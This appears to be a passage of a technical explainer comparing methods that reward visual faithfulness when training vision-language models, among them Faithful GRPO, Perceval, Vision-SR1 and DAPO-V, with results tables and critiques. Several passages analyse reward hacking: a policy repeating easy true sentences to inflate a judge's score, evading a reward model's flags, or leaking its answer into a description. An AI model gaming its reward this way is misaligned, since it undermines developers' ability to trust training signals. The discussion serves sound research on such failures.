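VALOR trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO, without using the detector as a reward. Most of the reward comes from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which receives the question, the plan and the code, but not the image. Gemini gives four separate yes-or-no marks, for whether the plan is logical, accounts for the attributes in the question, accounts for the spatial relations, and matches the code. It can identify a plan that treats "the leftmost sofa" as any sofa, but it cannot check whether the image contains a sofa.

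Marsili and Gkioxari marked 100 outputs by hand to test the verifier. Gemini's marks matched theirs in 87% of cases, and most of its errors were too low. Two open models did far worse: Qwen3-8B matched in 15% of cases and Llama-3.2-11B in 7%. Random guessing would match a single yes-or-no mark about half the time, so a case probably counts as agreement only if all its marks match. Random guessing would match all of four marks about 6% of the time, close to Llama's result.

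Training with this verifier raised accuracy on Omni3D-Bench from 37.5% to 43.9%, about six more correct answers on its 100 test questions, but raised the average over all eight tests by less than two points. Better detection therefore helped VALOR more than better planning did.

Using the retrained detector in a reward would be a natural next step, and Marsili and Gkioxari suggest bringing such verifiers into reinforcement learning in future work. GPT-5-mini is needed only to prepare the labels, so each check during training would take no more compute than with the original detector.

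### Judging every sentence

Kancheti and colleagues use a VLM to judge the policy's reasoning sentence by sentence. In their method, Faithful GRPO, a program first discards sentences that make no claim about the image, such as "Let me look more closely". The judge receives the image, the question, the reasoning so far and one remaining sentence, and labels that sentence correct, incorrect or skip. For the photograph of a desk with one blue mug and no monitor, the labels might be:

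| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| There is a mug on the desk. | correct |
| The mug is red. | incorrect |
| There is no monitor. | correct |
| Both sides need to be compared. | skip |

The faithfulness score is the share of judged sentences that are correct, which is 2/3 here. The judge can handle the colour and the negation, unlike a detector that receives only nouns.

The instructions for repeated claims are inconsistent. One appendix treats a repeated claim as incorrect, while the printed prompt allows either "correct" or "skip". If the judge labels every repetition correct, a policy could hack the reward by repeating an easy true sentence.

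#### Faithfulness as a constraint

Faithful GRPO does not simply add this score to the reward. It sets a target of 0.95 for the average faithfulness of responses with correct answers, and adjusts the weight λ of the faithfulness signal after each batch:

new λ = λ + 0.05 × (0.95 − average faithfulness)

The faithfulness weight starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 5. If average faithfulness is 0.75, the weight rises by 0.01. Once the average passes 0.95, the weight falls. The box reward and the consistency signal have their own targets and weights. For consistency, a judge reads only the text and decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

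GRPO normally combines all rewards and then normalises the total within each group. Kancheti and colleagues normalise each signal separately:

A = A_task + λ_C · A_consistency + λ_S · A_faithfulness + λ_G · A_boxes

This prevents a signal with a wide range from dominating the others. It also magnifies small judging errors, just as GRPO magnifies a single detector miss, and λ can multiply the effect by up to 5.

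The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tests of spatial reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Visual claims judged correct | Answers that do not follow from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer and format reward | 65.2% | 72.7% | 26.1% |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2% | 86.0% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the first model's inconsistency as 24.5% instead of 26.1%, but the improvement is large either way. Over 1,000 steps, answer-only training had raised inconsistency from 7.4% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%.

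Kancheti and colleagues used one judge for training (Qwen3-VL-30B) and another for evaluation (GPT-5.4). This makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the training judge's preferences, although the two judges may share some errors. They also say they compare the sentence judge with human annotators, but the appendix they cite compares only the scoring of final answers, so the accuracy of the "correct" labels is unknown.

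How much the constraint contributes is also uncertain. Adding consistency and box scores to the ordinary reward gave 65.0% accuracy and 4.2% inconsistency, but those runs left out the sentence judge. With all three signals and weights fixed at 1, Faithful GRPO reached 66.3% accuracy and 1.1% inconsistency. Adjusting the weights added less than a point of accuracy. The constraint pushes the policy toward its target but does not guarantee that the policy reaches it. On the test questions, 86% of claims were correct, well below the training target of 95%.

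The other difficulty is the compute required. Each training step samples five responses to each of 128 questions, or 640 in all. If every answer were right and every response had five sentences about the image, the judge would have to run 3,200 times per step.

### Locating the false words

Faithful GRPO still gives a false sentence the same advantage as the true ones around it. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*. They trained a VLM called Perceval as a process reward model, which assesses the steps of a response as well as its result. Perceval takes the image, the question and the full response, checks each claim, and returns the exact phrases that contradict the image.

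Perceval learned to do this from examples in which Gemini-2.5-Pro had marked the errors in responses by Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the examples involve finding small objects in large images. During reinforcement learning, a program matches each returned phrase to the response and changes the advantage of its tokens:

A′ = A − α · |A|

All other tokens keep the original advantage A. With α at 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, a false phrase gets an advantage of +0.9 when the response's advantage is +1, and −1.1 when it is −1.

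The false phrase in a successful response still has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, though by slightly less than the rest of the response. Perceval therefore weakens the reinforcement of false reasoning that accompanies right answers but doesn't reverse it. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantage A is zero and Perceval has no effect. The benefit of this design is that it can't magnify a wrong verdict the way Faithful GRPO's separate normalisation can.

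Min and colleagues compared this training with ordinary GRPO on eight tests. Average accuracy, calculated from their scores, rose from 58.2% to 59.8% for the 3-billion-parameter policy and from 62.6% to 63.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. With the smaller policy, they also varied the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength α | V\* (finding small objects) | RealWorldQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
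| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 80.1% | 62.2% | 23.4% |
| 0.03 | 81.7% | 63.1% | 22.7% |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 26.3% |
| 0.3 | 78.5% | 61.8% | 22.0% |

The strongest penalty did worse than no penalty on all three tests. Min and colleagues think it penalized too many harmless words, because a flagged phrase such as "the mug is on the brick" also contains articles and prepositions. The differences on V\* are small. The test has only 191 images, and the gain at 0.1 amounts to six of them.

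#### Whether the policy learned to fool Perceval

The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking, arguing that a policy learning to evade Perceval's flags would have kept lowering the rate. But Xiao and colleagues saw a similar plateau in their visual reward and took it as a sign of hacking. The curve can't settle the question because it is computed from Perceval's own flags. Independent labels for some of the responses would be more informative, but Min and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the flags.

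Another experiment gives indirect evidence that the flags are useful. When the trained policy answers a question, a program cuts off its response just before the first flagged phrase and lets the policy continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised accuracy on V\* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common of 16 separate answers. Random cuts would probably not help this much, but Min and colleagues did not test them. On BLINK, the difference was only one point.

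### Answering from the description alone

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside model for the visual reward. The policy first writes a description that should contain everything needed to answer the question, then its reasoning and its answer. In a second pass, the same model receives the question and the description but not the image. If it still reaches the right answer, the description gets a reward of 1.

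The second pass adds less work than an outside judge would and needs no additional graphics cards. In one comparison, 20 training steps took about 10.5 hours with ordinary GRPO and 13 hours with the second pass, an increase of 24%, although elsewhere the paper reports an overhead of 10–15%.

This check catches omissions and errors that change the answer. Suppose a question asks how many mugs are on a desk, and there are two. The description "some mugs" is too vague to answer from, and "three mugs" leads to the wrong answer, so neither earns the reward except by a lucky guess. An invented monitor in the description would go unnoticed because it doesn't affect the count.

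The check can also miss an error that both passes share. Suppose the question is whether a photograph shows an office, and it does. The policy describes a monitor that isn't there because offices usually have one. In the second pass, the same association leads the model to answer "yes" because of the monitor, and the false description earns the reward. Comparing answers with the answer key exposes an error only if the error leads to a wrong answer. The model may also guess correctly without using the description, or the policy may write its answer into the description.

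The gains over an answer-only reward, trained on the same 47,000 examples, are modest but appear in all three models.

| Model | Average of seven tests, answer only | Average, with second pass | HallusionBench, answer only | HallusionBench, with second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

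Li and colleagues also measured what they call the language shortcut rate, which is how often a model answers correctly after a description from which Gemini-2.5-Flash cannot work out the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report an average of 9.8% with the second pass and 10.1% without it. The plain averages of their seven published rates are 8.73% and 8.74%. With the second pass, the rate fell on three tests, rose on three and stayed the same on one. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the plain average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%.

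The second pass seems to improve answers without clearly reducing these shortcuts, at least in the larger model. But the measure is imperfect because it treats an incomplete description the same as a false one.

### Checklists and missing facts

*PEARL* (2025) makes the reward depend on a visual checklist. For the desk, the checklist might include questions about the number and colour of the mugs and whether there is a monitor. Fixed questions make it harder for a policy to score well by describing only the keyboard. But they cover only what the checklist's writer thought to include, so a policy could pass and still describe a lamp that isn't there.

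Such a condition becomes stricter as the list gets longer. A policy that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a list of four questions 66% of the time. A wrong entry in the answer key would do more damage under this rule than under one that gives partial credit, because it could block the entire reward for an accurate response.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) takes missing facts into account as well as false ones. The omission rule shows why this could help. If its reward, with credit *a* and penalty *c*, also subtracts *m* for each fact on a reference list that the policy leaves out, naming a listed object pays when the detector finds it with a probability of more than

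(c − m) / (a + c)

If *a* is 1 and *c* is 3, an omission penalty of 1 lowers this threshold from 75% to 50%, so a policy would have less reason to leave out objects that the detector often misses.

As with the recall reward based on OWLv2, this works only if the list includes those objects. The list therefore needs a better source than the detector it is meant to correct, such as human annotations or a different model.

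### Errors that people also miss

Researchers usually test a detector or judge against human judgment, but people miss some hallucinations too. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often by having 65 volunteers check claims about images, with five people per claim and a 20-second limit. People readily noticed the error when a claim described a visibly cloudy sky as "clear and cloudless", but a false claim that a boat was "wooden" was hard to judge from the picture.

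Pang and colleagues call a hallucination obvious if at least four of the five people judged it correctly, and elusive if at most two did. They also count it as elusive if three were right but the median response took more than 12 seconds. Their dataset has 1,114 obvious hallucinations, 715 elusive ones and 899 examples without hallucinations.

Five people are too few to classify a borderline claim reliably. If 60% of people would judge a claim correctly, it has a 34% chance of being classified as "obvious" (at least four of five volunteers judge it correctly) and a 32% chance of being classified as "elusive" (at most two do).

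Pang and colleagues' training method, DAPO-V, penalises wrong answers more heavily on questions that people find hard. It builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups containing both right and wrong answers. The extra penalty is proportional to the share of people who answered the question wrongly, so it is four times as large when 80% were wrong as when 20% were. As in Faithful GRPO, the penalty's overall weight rises while the model exceeds a set level of risk. DAPO-V does not divide by the group's standard deviation, because this would cancel the difference in weight between questions.

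| Model | Elusive, before training | Elusive, DAPO | Elusive, DAPO-V | Obvious, DAPO | Obvious, DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% | 80.6% | 82.0% |

The figures are accuracy on each kind of question. DAPO-V improves accuracy most on elusive questions and changes it little on obvious ones. A fixed extra penalty produces part of the improvement, reaching 63.8% on elusive questions for LLaVA-OneVision. All the rewards compare the policy's answers with reviewed reference answers, so the results are not evidence that a detector or judge could supply the same signal.

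In a separate blind test, ten people examined 100 hallucinated sentences from each version of LLaVA-OneVision. They noticed 70% of the original model's hallucinations, taking 12.4 seconds on average. Pang and colleagues report a higher detection rate and shorter times for the DAPO-V version. Besides making fewer errors on the elusive questions, that version therefore made errors that were easier to spot.

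A quick human check of a visual reward could approve a judge that accepts "wooden boat", because the people checking may make the same mistake. Detectors also do badly on attributes like the boat's material, so agreement between a detector and a person is not always strong evidence. Giving annotators more time or a magnified view would help with some claims, but others may be impossible to settle from the image.

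### Which claims suit a detector

The next table compares the resources that four checks need for one group of four responses. Each response gives the right answer and has five sentences about the image, each naming one object.

| Check | Extra model runs | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrained detector | 20 detector queries | presence, number and position of objects | misses small or crowded objects |
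| sentence judge, as in Faithful GRPO | 20 runs of a VLM | most claims about the image | may share the policy's expectations |
| Perceval | 4 runs of a VLM | most claims about the image | no effect when all four rewards are equal |
| second pass, as in Vision-SR1 | 4 runs of the policy without the image | whether the description supports the answer | ignores false details that do not change the answer |

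A detector query usually takes much less compute than running a large VLM. It also returns a box that a person can inspect, whereas a judge's verdict of "correct" may come with no evidence. A detector is therefore the best first choice for checking claims that a familiar object is present. Requiring two detectors to agree can make the verdict safer, but it leaves some objects undecided.

**Counting** suits a good detector that removes duplicate boxes, but not every detector is good enough. Even with the retrained Grounding DINO, VALOR scored 75.9% on CountBenchQA, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.5% and Gemini-2.0-Flash 88.6% by answering directly. Carion and colleagues' counting results for SAM 3 suggest that newer detectors can do better. Crowded scenes remain difficult because boxes around separate objects overlap and can look like duplicates.

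Detectors work well for **position** if a program compares the boxes. Marsili and Gkioxari found that Grounding DINO could not handle a query such as "the rightmost chair". VALOR therefore detects every chair and selects the box whose centre is furthest to the right. The same method works for left, above and below. "Behind" and "in front of" also require an estimate of depth.

A VLM is better suited to checking colours, materials and actions, and it can examine a crop around the detected object, as VALOR does for colour. A language model must work out what negated and hedged sentences claim before a detector can help check them. A detector can't check the trend in a chart, the wording of a sign or a conclusion drawn from several observations, because none of these is a suitable object for it to look for.
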